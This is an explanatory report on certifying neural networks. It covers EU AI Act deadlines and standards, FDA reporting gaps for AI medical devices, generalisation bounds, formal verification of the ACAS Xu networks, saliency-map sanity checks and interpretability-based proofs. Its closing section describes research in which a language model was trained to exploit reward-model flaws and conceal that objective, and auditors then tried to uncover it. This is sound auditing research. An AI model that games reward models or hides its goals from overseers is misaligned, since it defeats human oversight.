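Nobody has to produce an Annex IV file yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Under the original Act, all the rules would have applied by August 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment that changed these dates also clarifies a grace period for systems already on the market.

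The European Union cited late technical standards as one reason for the delay. The Commission had wanted the start date to depend on whether supporting measures were ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the duties will begin whether or not the standards exist.

A maker can comply with the law without following such standards, but following them makes compliance much easier to show. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each published standard and, if it accurately reflects the law, has it listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a maker who follows the standard meets the legal requirements it covers.

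The first of these standards appeared in July 2026. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies responsible, describes it as a quality management standard for organisations that provide AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that its listing took effect on 14 October. The standard covers company procedures in every sector, so it can help a maker of X-ray software keep its records in order, but it doesn't specify how many images of untreated patients are enough.

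The more technical standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment as a draft in May. The iTeh Standards catalogue lists planned publication dates of January 2027 for the cybersecurity standard (*prEN 18282*) and May 2027 for the standard on logging, the automatic recording of what a system does (*prEN 18229-1*). According to Luxembourg's official quality website, Portail Qualité, the responsible committee has published 18 documents and is still developing 35.

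The standards bodies have also decided to let a draft skip the final vote if it wins approval at the comment stage, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. Makers may therefore get a first edition with known faults, though that is probably better than having no standard when the duties begin.

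Annex IV will not apply directly to the runway detector or to a driverless car. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, only a handful of the Act's articles apply to aircraft, cars and other products in a separate list. Regulators must take the high-risk requirements "into account" when they write rules for those sectors. The wording for aviation is in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, and the Act's final provisions, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER XIII*, also cover motor vehicles. The 2026 amendment moved machinery to the same list, and the Commission must write AI requirements into machinery law in time for August 2028, according to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*. The camera that stops a robot arm will therefore fall under machinery law, while the X-ray reader will fall under both the AI Act and medical device law, with a single technical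 file for both.

### What makers publish about medical AI

No European files are due yet, so the best evidence on how complete the records are comes from the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a summary for each device it clears. It clears most of them because they are substantially equivalent to devices already on sale.

Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, examined the summaries of 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and July 2023. Six team members checked which items each summary included.

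| Item | Devices without it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Design of the study | 323 | 46.7% |
| Sample size | 368 | 53.3% |
| Sensitivity (share of sick patients the device finds) | 525 | 76.0% |
| Number of study sites | 564 | 81.6% |
| Test data available online | 612 | 88.6% |
| Demographic make-up of the patients | 660 | 95.5% |

The sensitivity figure overstates the problem, because some of these devices only sharpen images or measure organs and don't make diagnoses. The missing sample sizes are harder to excuse. Among the summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. If 30 of 300 patients had a collapsed lung and the network found them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 10%, according to the rule of three.

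Reporting has improved in some ways and worsened in others. Lin and colleagues found test data online for 28% of the devices cleared from 2021 onwards, compared with less than 2% of earlier ones. But only 13% of the summaries for the newer devices gave results of a safety assessment, down from 37%.

A separate review, *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, covered the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Patients' race or ethnicity appeared in 15.5% of the summaries. Only 16.7% of the devices had a reported plan for future changes, which sets out what the maker may alter after clearance and how it will test the result. The low figure doesn't necessarily mean the records are incomplete, since a maker who intends no such changes doesn't need a plan.

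The evidence is thinnest on whether AI medical devices make patients better off. An August 2026 census, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, covered devices cleared up to December 2025 and also searched published studies and trial registrations. It found that 3 of the 1,357 devices had been tested on patient outcomes.

Public documentation covers the four records unevenly. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 study, scored 14 medical imaging products on a questionnaire about their public documentation, and they received between 6.4% and 60.9% of the available points. All 14 makers specified the network's inputs and outputs. Five disclosed where the training data came from, and three described how people had annotated them, so a reader could not have used most of the products' documentation to answer a question about chest drains.

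None of this shows that the FDA reviewed the devices carelessly, because what makers submit, what FDA reviewers evaluate and what the public sees are three different things, as Lui and Wang (2026) point out in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*. Abdul Rahman Diab and William Lotter of the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, who have developed FDA-cleared devices, suspect that nearly all AI devices for measuring images were tested on clinical data, even where the summary mentions no such tests, according to Carey's *U.S. FDA may need to clarify SaMD validation standards*. In Diab and Lotter's experience, the FDA expects test data from several hospitals that supplied no training data.

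They may well be right, and their experience gives their view some weight, although developers of cleared devices have an interest in the reputation of the process. Even if they are right, that doesn't help a hospital choose between two products. Diab and Lotter accept this and recommend mandatory checklists for what the summaries report.

### When the maker bought the model

If a device maker starts from a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company has trained, Annex IV requires the maker to describe how it used and modified that model. But the maker can't describe training data that the supplier keeps secret.

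Suppliers keep much about their models secret. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with a point for each one on which a company disclosed enough. Seven companies submitted reports on their practices, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

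The companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and how people used the models after release and what effects that had. These gaps fall in the second, third and fourth records. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a reader can't tell how much of a high score comes from memorization.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the 2025 edition used new criteria. Some of the fall may therefore come from harder criteria. Companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not. IBM's score suggests that the other companies could disclose far more if they wanted to, or if customers and regulators insisted.

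### Which questions need access

The FAA objected that the paperwork in the draft aviation standard covers how a model is made more than how it behaves, and critics can raise the same objection here. It is fair for the training record, because someone could read a complete log of settings and loss values without learning that the X-ray network was relying on drains in the images.

The objection is weaker against the other records. Test reports do describe behaviour, although the maker usually takes the measurements. Behaviour is also easy to misread without the data record, as with the 80% figure, which was accurate but useless.

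Like the runway detector's list of conditions, documents include only what their writers thought to record. A datasheet written in good faith could leave out the chest drains, but a radiologist with access to the images could count them in an afternoon.

| Question about the X-ray reader | What an outsider needs |
|---|---|
| Does the maker offer it for newborns? | Statement of intended use |
| Who labelled the pictures, and how? | Data record |
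| Are the labels right, and how many pictures show a drain? | The pictures and their labels |
| Do any patients appear in both the training set and the test set? | Patient lists for both sets |
| How many cases does it miss at this hospital? | Permission to run the network on the hospital's own pictures |
| Which computations inside the network produce its answer? | The weights |
| Would training it again give the same result? | The data, the code and enough computing power |

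Documents alone are enough for only the first two rows. Access to the data or weights can also expose things a developer would rather conceal, and it helped auditors find a goal that researchers had hidden in a language model.

Such access is uncommon. Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce their evaluations, and that only some let third parties assess a model before release. In medical imaging, *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* describes how a lack of shared code and data makes it hard for outsiders to check even algorithms in peer-reviewed papers.

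Makers have good reasons for refusing. X-rays are private medical records, and once test pictures are public, competitors can train on them. But Diab and Lotter also propose a third-party database for validating performance. An outside body could keep a set of X-rays that no maker had seen and run each network on them, without releasing the pictures or inspecting the weights. If a network correctly identified collapsed lungs in 60 out of 60 untreated patients, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 5% of such cases. A network that relied on chest drains to identify collapsed lungs would fail on the first few, because untreated patients don't have drains.

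## Mathematical guarantees of generalisation and robustness

Testing a network shows how often it was wrong on the test cases. Mathematical methods can extend that result to untested cases, with a stated margin of error. For some networks, they can also prove that a property holds for every input in a range, even when there are far too many inputs to test one by one.

### What 10,000 test pictures guarantee

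Suppose the aircraft-spotting camera mislabels 200 of 10,000 test pictures, an error rate of 2%. Luck may have made that figure too low. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how much luck can matter. If r is the true error rate and r̂ the rate measured on n independent pictures, then

P(|r − r̂| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For 95% confidence, the right-hand side has to equal 0.05. Solving for the margin ε gives

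ε = √(ln(2/0.05) / (2n)) = √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014

The true error rate is therefore at most about 3.4%. The formula does not depend on the network's size or design, so it works equally well for a network that nobody understands. However, the limit it gives is loose for networks that make very few errors. If the camera had made no mistakes, the rule of three would give a much tighter limit of 0.03%.

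As with the runway detector, counting flights is safer than counting pictures. If the 10,000 pictures come from 300 flights, the margin is nearly 8 percentage points.

The test pictures must also resemble those the camera will meet. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, define generalisation error as the total probability of the inputs that a network N gets wrong:

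G = Σ 1[N(x) ≠ f(x)] × O(x)

Here f(x) is the right answer, the bracket equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, and O(x) is the probability that input x occurs in service. For a given O, this is the probability of failure on demand in the industrial standard IEC 61508. The result depends on O. If the camera is wrong on 1% of clear pictures and 11% of hazy ones, and one picture in ten is hazy, its error rate is 2%. At an airport where half the pictures are hazy, the rate is 6%, above the supposed limit of 3.4%.

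EASA and Daedalean studied this kind of guarantee in two joint projects, the first on a camera for landing guidance and the second on a camera that detects other aircraft. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, conclude that no performance guarantee holds unless the incoming data fit the distribution identified during development. They therefore want the system to check in flight that the data fit.

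### Why bounds based on size fail

The margin of 1.4 points assumes that engineers test a single finished network. If they test M versions on the same pictures, the chance that at least one result misleads them is up to M times as large, and the margin becomes

ε = √(ln(2M/0.05) / (2n))

It rises only to 1.8 points for twenty versions fixed in advance. Cima and colleagues accept reusing a test set in this way if developers control it carefully. An engineer who adjusts the network after every test has no fixed list of versions to count.

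Classical learning theory applies the same reasoning to the training data, so developers would not need a separate test set. But training uses the pictures to choose the weights, so M has to be the number of networks that training could have produced. AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier, has about 60 million weights and was trained on 1.2 million pictures. If each weight uses 32 bits, M is 2 to the power of 1.9 billion and the margin is about 2,350 percentage points. The bound is correct but useless, since no error rate can exceed 100%.

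The VC dimension, a more refined measure of what a network can learn, has the same problem because it also grows with the network. A second objection, from a 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, is based on experiments in which networks learned pictures with random labels. With ten possible labels, such a network can match every training label but be wrong on 90% of new pictures. A bound that depends only on the network's size and the number of training pictures has to allow for this gap of 90 percentage points, so it cannot guarantee a smaller gap when the same network is trained on correct labels.

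Newer bounds measure how far training moved the network instead of how large it is. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, give the general form of one family, known as PAC-Bayesian bounds:

r ≤ r̂ + ε(KL(Q‖P), n, δ), with probability at least 1 − δ

This time r̂ is the error on the training data. P is a probability distribution over the weights, chosen before training, Q is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far Q is from P. A network with millions of weights can have a small margin if Q stays close to P. Strictly, the guarantee applies to a weighted vote among networks drawn from Q, not to the single network with fixed weights that an aircraft would carry.

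Sanae Lotfi, Marc Finzi and colleagues tightened generalisation bounds considerably in 2022 by compressing the networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, they guaranteed an error rate of at most about 58%, compared with 90% for random guessing. In 2024 Lotfi and colleagues obtained bounds better than random guessing for language models with up to 70 billion weights. These results help explain why large networks generalise, but they are weak evidence for a certifier, because testing any network on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures gives its error rate with a margin of 1.4 percentage points.

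EASA's MLEAP project tested several generalisation bounds on aviation tasks, including transcribing air traffic control speech and detecting aircraft damage. According to the *MLEAP Final report* (2024), the bounds were precise for moderately sized networks and inconclusive for deep ones. Some measures based on the magnitude of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose between two networks could pick the worse one. The project's contractors recommend supplementing bounds with statistical tests, simulation and error analysis.

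A company seeking approval would do better to focus on building a large, independent and untouched test set. *Generalization in Deep Learning* finds that bounds from held-out data can be numerically tight for deep networks generally, so certifiers don't have to wait for a better theory of deep learning before using such bounds.

### One property of a collision-avoidance network

Formal verification can rule out a disastrous answer to a particular input, which an average error rate cannot do. The standard example is ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for drones. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 networks to reproduce the table in less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft are at the same height.

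Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, use these networks as a test case. Each has 300 units in six layers and about 13,000 weights. The five inputs are:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft in feet;
- θ, the direction of the other aircraft, measured from the drone's heading;
- ψ, the other aircraft's heading relative to the drone's;
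- v₁ and v₂, the speeds of the drone and the other aircraft in feet per second.

The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak and strong turns to the left and right. The option with the lowest score becomes the advice.

One property requires that if another aircraft is close, almost straight ahead and flying towards the drone, the network must not advise that the way is clear. In symbols, with angles in radians:

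1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v₁ ≥ 980, v₂ ≥ 960

⟹ y(clear) > min(y(weak left), y(strong left), y(weak right), y(strong right))

Guy Katz and colleagues checked this property and nine others with Reluplex, a solver they published in 2017. Reluplex exploits the simplicity of the network's units, each of which adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with zero. This replacement is called ReLU. If it were known which totals were negative, the remaining calculations would be linear, and the simplex method, a long-established technique for linear inequalities, could determine whether any permitted input breaks the property. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of negative and positive totals, a 91-digit number.

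Reluplex avoids examining most combinations of active and inactive ReLU units. It first treats each unit's input sum and output as separate variables and uses the simplex method to search for values that would break the property. If a unit's two values violate the ReLU rule, which sets the output to the sum when the sum is positive and to zero otherwise, the solver corrects them and continues. When the same unit keeps needing correction, the solver splits the problem into one case where the sum is negative and one where it is not. The property holds if no case contains a violation.

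A network with two units shows why splitting helps. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

a = max(0, x), b = max(0, −x), y = a + b

Suppose we want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5. If the solver uses only the fact that a and b each lie between 0 and 1, y could be as high as 2, so the proof fails. The solver can then split on the first unit. When x is zero or more, a equals x and b is zero, so y is at most 1. When x is negative, a is zero and b equals −x, so y is also at most 1. Because one split fixes the state of both units, the solver examines two cases instead of four.

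In the original experiments, each check took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. At VNN-COMP, an annual contest for verification programs, the time limit per check in 2026 was 116 seconds. Three programs completed all 186 checks, proving the property in 139 and finding an input that breaks it in the other 47. The proofs cover every value in the range, including those between the points of any test grid. Each violation gives engineers an exact situation to investigate.

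### Logic puzzles inside a network

Katz and colleagues also proved that checking a ReLU network is NP-complete. They did so by building logic puzzles into networks. Such a puzzle lists conditions like "A or B or C", some with a "not" in them, and asks for truth values that satisfy them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, one ReLU unit is enough to evaluate a condition:

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c)

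The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the results for all conditions gives the number satisfied, and further units rule out in-between values such as 0.5. The network's output can then reach the maximum exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A program that could verify every network quickly could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly, which no known method can do. Verification is NP-complete because it is at least as hard as solving these puzzles, and because a claimed violation is easy to check by running the network once.

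The theorem concerns the worst case. In the 2026 contest, four programs solved all 100 of these puzzles, which had up to 100 variables each. An engineer can conclude from the theorem that some networks will be hard to verify, but not whether a particular network will be.

### How far verification scales

The table shows a selection of networks from Ladner and colleagues. A case counts as solved if the program proves the property or finds a violation.

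| Task | Weights | Inputs | Cases | Solved by the best program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Estimating the remaining life of an aircraft part | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| Recognising traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 80% |
| Sorting small pictures into 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| Classifying photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

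The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 cases (94%) in the main part of the contest. The image cases are harder than average because their proposers removed many that a simple method could prove. A case counts as solved if a program either proves that the network meets the requirement or finds a violation. All 36 solved traffic-sign cases were violations.

A network's size is again a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, while two small vision transformers, which use the architecture behind most language models, have only about 70,000 weights each. The winner solved 61.5% of the 200 transformer cases, and another program, ACT, reported proofs for all of them. ACT's result deserves caution because it gave ten wrong answers on other networks, and the transformer set left out most cases with known violations, which would expose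 a false proof.

Verification programs can have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in a contest for these programs, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even the winner gave one. Many programs also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer that runs the network rounds its numbers, so a proof with a small margin may not hold on the aircraft. An authority should ask for a proof that covers the network in its final, rounded form and that a second program can check. The contest's organisers have made checkable proofs a long-term goal.

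Developers can train networks so that their robustness is easier to prove, but this makes them less accurate. Ladner and colleagues list a network that labels 83.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. For 66.0% of the pictures, the label is right and a proof shows that it can't change if each colour value shifts by at most 2 steps out of 255. For a network trained to withstand 8 steps, the figures are 57.2% and 35.5%. Networks trained without regard to proofs get more than 95% right. A regulator that required provable robustness could therefore get a detector that misses more pedestrians in ordinary weather.

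### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a robustness guarantee for networks of any size, because it never looks inside them. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and reports the most common label. A slightly altered picture produces nearly the same collection of noisy copies, so the vote can't change much. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that no alteration smaller than

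R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can change the winner. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose colour values run from 0 to 1, σ is 0.5 and the network labels all 1,000 noisy copies "drone". By the rule of three, p₁ is at least 0.997 and p₂ at most 0.003, with 95% confidence. The radius is then

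R = 0.25 × (2.75 + 2.75) ≈ 1.37

The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. In a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a radius of 1.37 allows every value to shift by 0.0035, less than one step out of 255. A raindrop that turned 100 black pixels white would have a size of √300, or about 17, far outside the guarantee. The vote also takes a lot of computation, since a camera that takes ten pictures a second would need 10,000 runs of the network every second.

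Smoothing therefore protects better against an attacker who makes tiny changes to a picture than against weather or dirt.

### Why nobody can write "is a pedestrian" as a formula

A proof covers only the property that someone has specified. Vidot and colleagues observe that engineers can't define, in text or in a model, every way a runway may look under different weather, light and sensor errors. Engineers instead supply millions of pictures and rely on these examples to complete the requirement. Pedestrian detection has the same problem, because a formula that identified every picture containing a pedestrian would itself be a perfect detector and make the network unnecessary.

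The objection is weaker for ACAS Xu, whose inputs are the distances, angles and speeds that engineers already use to describe a safe encounter. But someone still has to choose the right property to prove. At the speeds in the example above, the two aircraft close a gap of 1,800 feet in less than a second, so the proof can't show that the drone receives its warning in time to turn.

For cameras, researchers have tried to avoid defining the object by requiring only robustness, which means that the label stays the same when the picture changes slightly, whatever the picture shows. The networks that estimate the remaining life of an aircraft part, which Collins Aerospace contributed to the contest, must meet a similar requirement that the estimate not move the wrong way when certain readings shift in one direction. Checking such properties can expose real faults, but they are far from sufficient,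 because a detector that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust.

Another approach uses a second network to draw the pictures. In one example from the contest, an aircraft steers itself along a taxiway by camera. A generator network takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for changes in the surroundings, and draws the view for the steering network. Together they form one network with four inputs, so engineers can state the property to be proved in terms of where the aircraft is. Several programs solved all 60 cases. But a proof covers only pictures that the generator can draw, so it probably doesn't apply to wet taxiways if the generator's training pictures included none.

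The objection therefore holds for perception, the task for which engineers most want neural networks, but it is a poor reason to reject proofs for controllers with a few measured inputs. EASA's MLEAP project also found that engineers can sometimes verify a property across all inputs when a system has few dimensions.

### Guaranteed safe AI

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious use of proofs in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling out harm.

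For the robot arm in a factory, the world model would describe how the arm moves, how people walk and what the camera records. The specification might require that the arm never touch a person at more than a given speed. This avoids defining a person in pixels, but it moves the hard part of the specification problem into the world model, which now has to describe how people appear to the camera, including in poor light and unfamiliar clothing.

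Critics question the model of the world that such proofs depend on. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model in enough detail. The first point applies to all engineering, but bridge builders manage well with imperfect models because decades of measurement have tested those models and the builders add a safety margin. Nobody has a comparable model of how people behave around robots, let alone of how a whole society would respond to an advanced AI system.

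Bensalem and colleagues judge that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for safety-critical systems with learned components, and doubt that a faultless network exists for any real-world task. They propose statistical guarantees for each component, which engineers would extend to the whole system. This approach fits better with how aviation authorities already assess hardware, but it faces the same limits on testing at the highest assurance levels.

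### Proofs written by AI

Formal verification used to require so much expert labour that few projects could afford it. This is becoming less of an obstacle because AI systems now write very large machine-checked proofs. In *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, Vojdani (2026) says the main weakness of AI agents is that they make things up, and the weakness of formal verification is how much work modelling takes. The first weakness matters little in machine-checked proofs because a checking program rejects any false step.

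AI can also build the verification programs. Two people at Stony Brook University wrote Vibecheck in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. It came second in the 2026 contest, solving 3,108 cases, 56 fewer than the winner, with no wrong answers.

When proofs are easy to produce, developers also have more reason to leave the network out of the product. In a talk, *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark argued that developers need not deploy the powerful networks they train. An AI system could instead write an ordinary program and a proof that the program is correct. Tegmark reported success rates from 27% to 82% for AI, depending on the programming language, and expected them to improve soon. For a controller like ACAS Xu, this approach could give certifiers a program they can read and trace. It is less promising for cameras, because nobody has written an ordinary program that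 recognises pedestrians as well as a network does.

Proofs have become practical mainly for components whose requirements engineers can already write down. If a drone maker wants approval for a network with five measured inputs, an authority can now reasonably ask for proofs, since programs can complete each one in under two minutes. For the robot arm, AI could write both the world model and the proof, but the checker would confirm only that the conclusion follows from the model, so somebody would still have to compare the model with real factories. An inspector can read the ACAS Xu property in a minute, however long its proof, but a model of how people move and look on a factory floor would be a large piece of software with its own errors.

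## Interpretability and learning theory: what an auditor could learn from inside a network

For some tasks, such as detecting a collapsed lung on an X-ray, nobody can write down a property to prove, so an auditor could instead try to find out how the network reaches its answers. People who expect deep learning to become better understood may mean an explanation of a single output, an account of the mechanism inside a trained network, or a theory of how training produces networks.

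### One network, three kinds of understanding

Suppose again that an X-ray network has learned to spot chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. The table shows what a certifier could learn about it from each kind of understanding.

| Kind of understanding | Possible finding | Use to a certifier | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of one output | On this X-ray, the drain raised the score for "collapsed lung" more than anything else | Finding the cause of a particular mistake | Whether drains matter on other X-rays |
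| Mechanism of one network | Certain units respond to tubes, and the diagnosis depends mainly on them | Predicting that the network will miss untreated patients | Whether a retrained version would work the same way |
| Theory of training | Networks usually pick up conspicuous patterns before faint ones | Spotting risky training data in advance | Whether this network relies on drains |

A complete account of a network's mechanism would also explain each of its outputs, but researchers have come close to such an account only for very small networks. Even for those, knowing how the network works doesn't explain why training produced that mechanism.

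Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that certifiers should use explanations to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". They compare explanations to the inspection of a structure. An inspector would check whether a network's explanations agree with known physics, such as conservation laws, and would treat unstable explanations in a region as a sign that the network is unreliable there. This could work for a network that predicts the airflow over a wing, but it is harder to apply to pedestrian detection, where no physical law separates good reasons from bad ones. Vinuesa and colleagues also warn that explanations can be illusory and need to be tested themselves.

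### Heatmaps and networks with random weights

The usual explanation of a single output is a heatmap, also called a saliency map, which colours each pixel by how much it mattered. The simplest kind uses a gradient, as training does, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights:

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

Here S is the network's score for a label and x is the picture. If a pixel's gradient is 3, brightening that pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. For a two-input network with S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so it changes whenever the weights do.

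In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this holds for heatmaps of real networks. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a heatmap that depends on that learning should change.

| Method | How it works | Result with random weights |
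|---|---|---|
| Gradient | The formula above | Changes |
| GradCAM | Gradient with respect to the last layer of image features | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back through the network | Barely changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of the previous two | Barely changes |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients combined with the pixel values | Looks similar, but the pattern of positive and negative values disappears |

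The last row shows how easily people can misjudge a heatmap by looking at it. A black pixel has the value zero, so multiplying it by any gradient gives zero. The heatmap of a white digit on a black background therefore keeps the shape of the digit, whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training, and its pictures looked strikingly similar to some of the heatmaps.

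A further test used networks trained on shuffled labels, so the networks learned nothing they could use on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit in a picture of a zero. An inspector who saw only that heatmap might have approved a network that could not read digits.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) defends some of the methods that failed. It uses pictures with several objects, only one of which determines the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its heatmaps for a trained network differed clearly from those for a random one, so the original failures depended partly on the task. The paper still accepts that an explanation which ignores the network is useless for finding the network's faults, and notes that nobody knows what the correct heatmap would be.

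Randomising the weights takes little work, so an authority could reasonably ask any applicant who submits heatmaps to repeat the test on its own network and images. A method that fails has no value as evidence in that case, and even a method that passes may be wrong about why the network gave its answer.

### From mechanism to proof

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its explanations of what some part of a network does are often persuasive, but a certifier needs a way to tell how much of the behaviour they cover. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) provides one by turning the explanation into a proof.

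Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, which leaves about 13,000 mistakes per network.

All 151 networks work in much the same way. A transformer's attention step gives each item in the input a share of influence over the output. In these networks, a number's share depends almost entirely on its size, and is about 3.4 times the share of a number that is smaller by 1. The network then copies the numbers into its output in proportion to their shares. For the input 12, 50, 7, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the influence, 49 gets about 23% and the other two get practically none, so the output is 50.

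Gross and colleagues wrote programs that calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for a network from its weights. The programs use an explanation of how the network works to skip cases, and they assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out. The table shows three of the 102 strategies.

| Proof | Knowledge used | Guaranteed accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: the program runs every input | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
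| Cubic | The network's separate paths, and the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters | 95.3% | about 34 million |
| Sub-cubic | Also the link between a number's size and its share of influence | 70.2% | about 2 million |

The cubic proof checks only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For the input 7, 12, 50, 20, it checks simpler versions such as 7, 7, 50, 20 and 12, 12, 50, 20. Gross and colleagues proved that if a network of this kind is right on all the simpler versions, it is right on the original. The work is then proportional to 64³ instead of 64⁴.

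They measured understanding by counting how many numbers someone who accepted the explanation would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour. The count fell from about a billion for brute force to about 16,000 for the cubic proof and 8,000 for the sub-cubic one, so better understanding went with shorter proofs. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was tighter for networks that the explanation fitted more closely. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes how the method can grade any account of a mechanism, however researchers arrived at it, whereas heatmaps have no comparable test.

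With four numbers, a computer that runs a million inputs a second could check them all in 17 seconds, so a certifier would not need the shorter proofs. With ten numbers, the same computer would need about 36,000 years, but the cubic proof would take only about six times as long as it does with four.

The resulting guarantee is looser. A network that is right 99.92% of the time is certified for only 95.3%, and the gap of 4.6 percentage points reflects looseness in the proof rather than errors by the network. The gap widens as more of the calculation relies on approximations. In these networks, the main pattern in the attention step is about 600 times stronger than the next one, so ignoring the rest does little harm. But that pattern comes from multiplying several matrices, or tables of weights. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined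 in the worst possible way, the calculated error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the guarantee useless.

Gross and colleagues call this the problem of compounding structureless noise. If an error could at worst triple in each layer, a ten-layer network could make it 59,000 times as large. Most such errors probably cancel in practice, but nobody has a short explanation of why, and a proof can't rely on an unexplained cancellation. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens. They ran into this problem even though their networks have a single layer and lack some standard parts of a language model.

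### Searching for a hidden objective

An auditor may not need to understand a network's whole mechanism to find out whether something is wrong. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested this with a game. One team trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it not to reveal this. *Diff Mining* (2026) reports that the model had learned 52 false claims about what reward models score highly, for example that they give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it is inappropriate.

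*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four other teams had to find the problem without knowing what it was, and three succeeded. The teams used behavioural tests, interpretability tools and searches of the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) adds that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without those samples failed.

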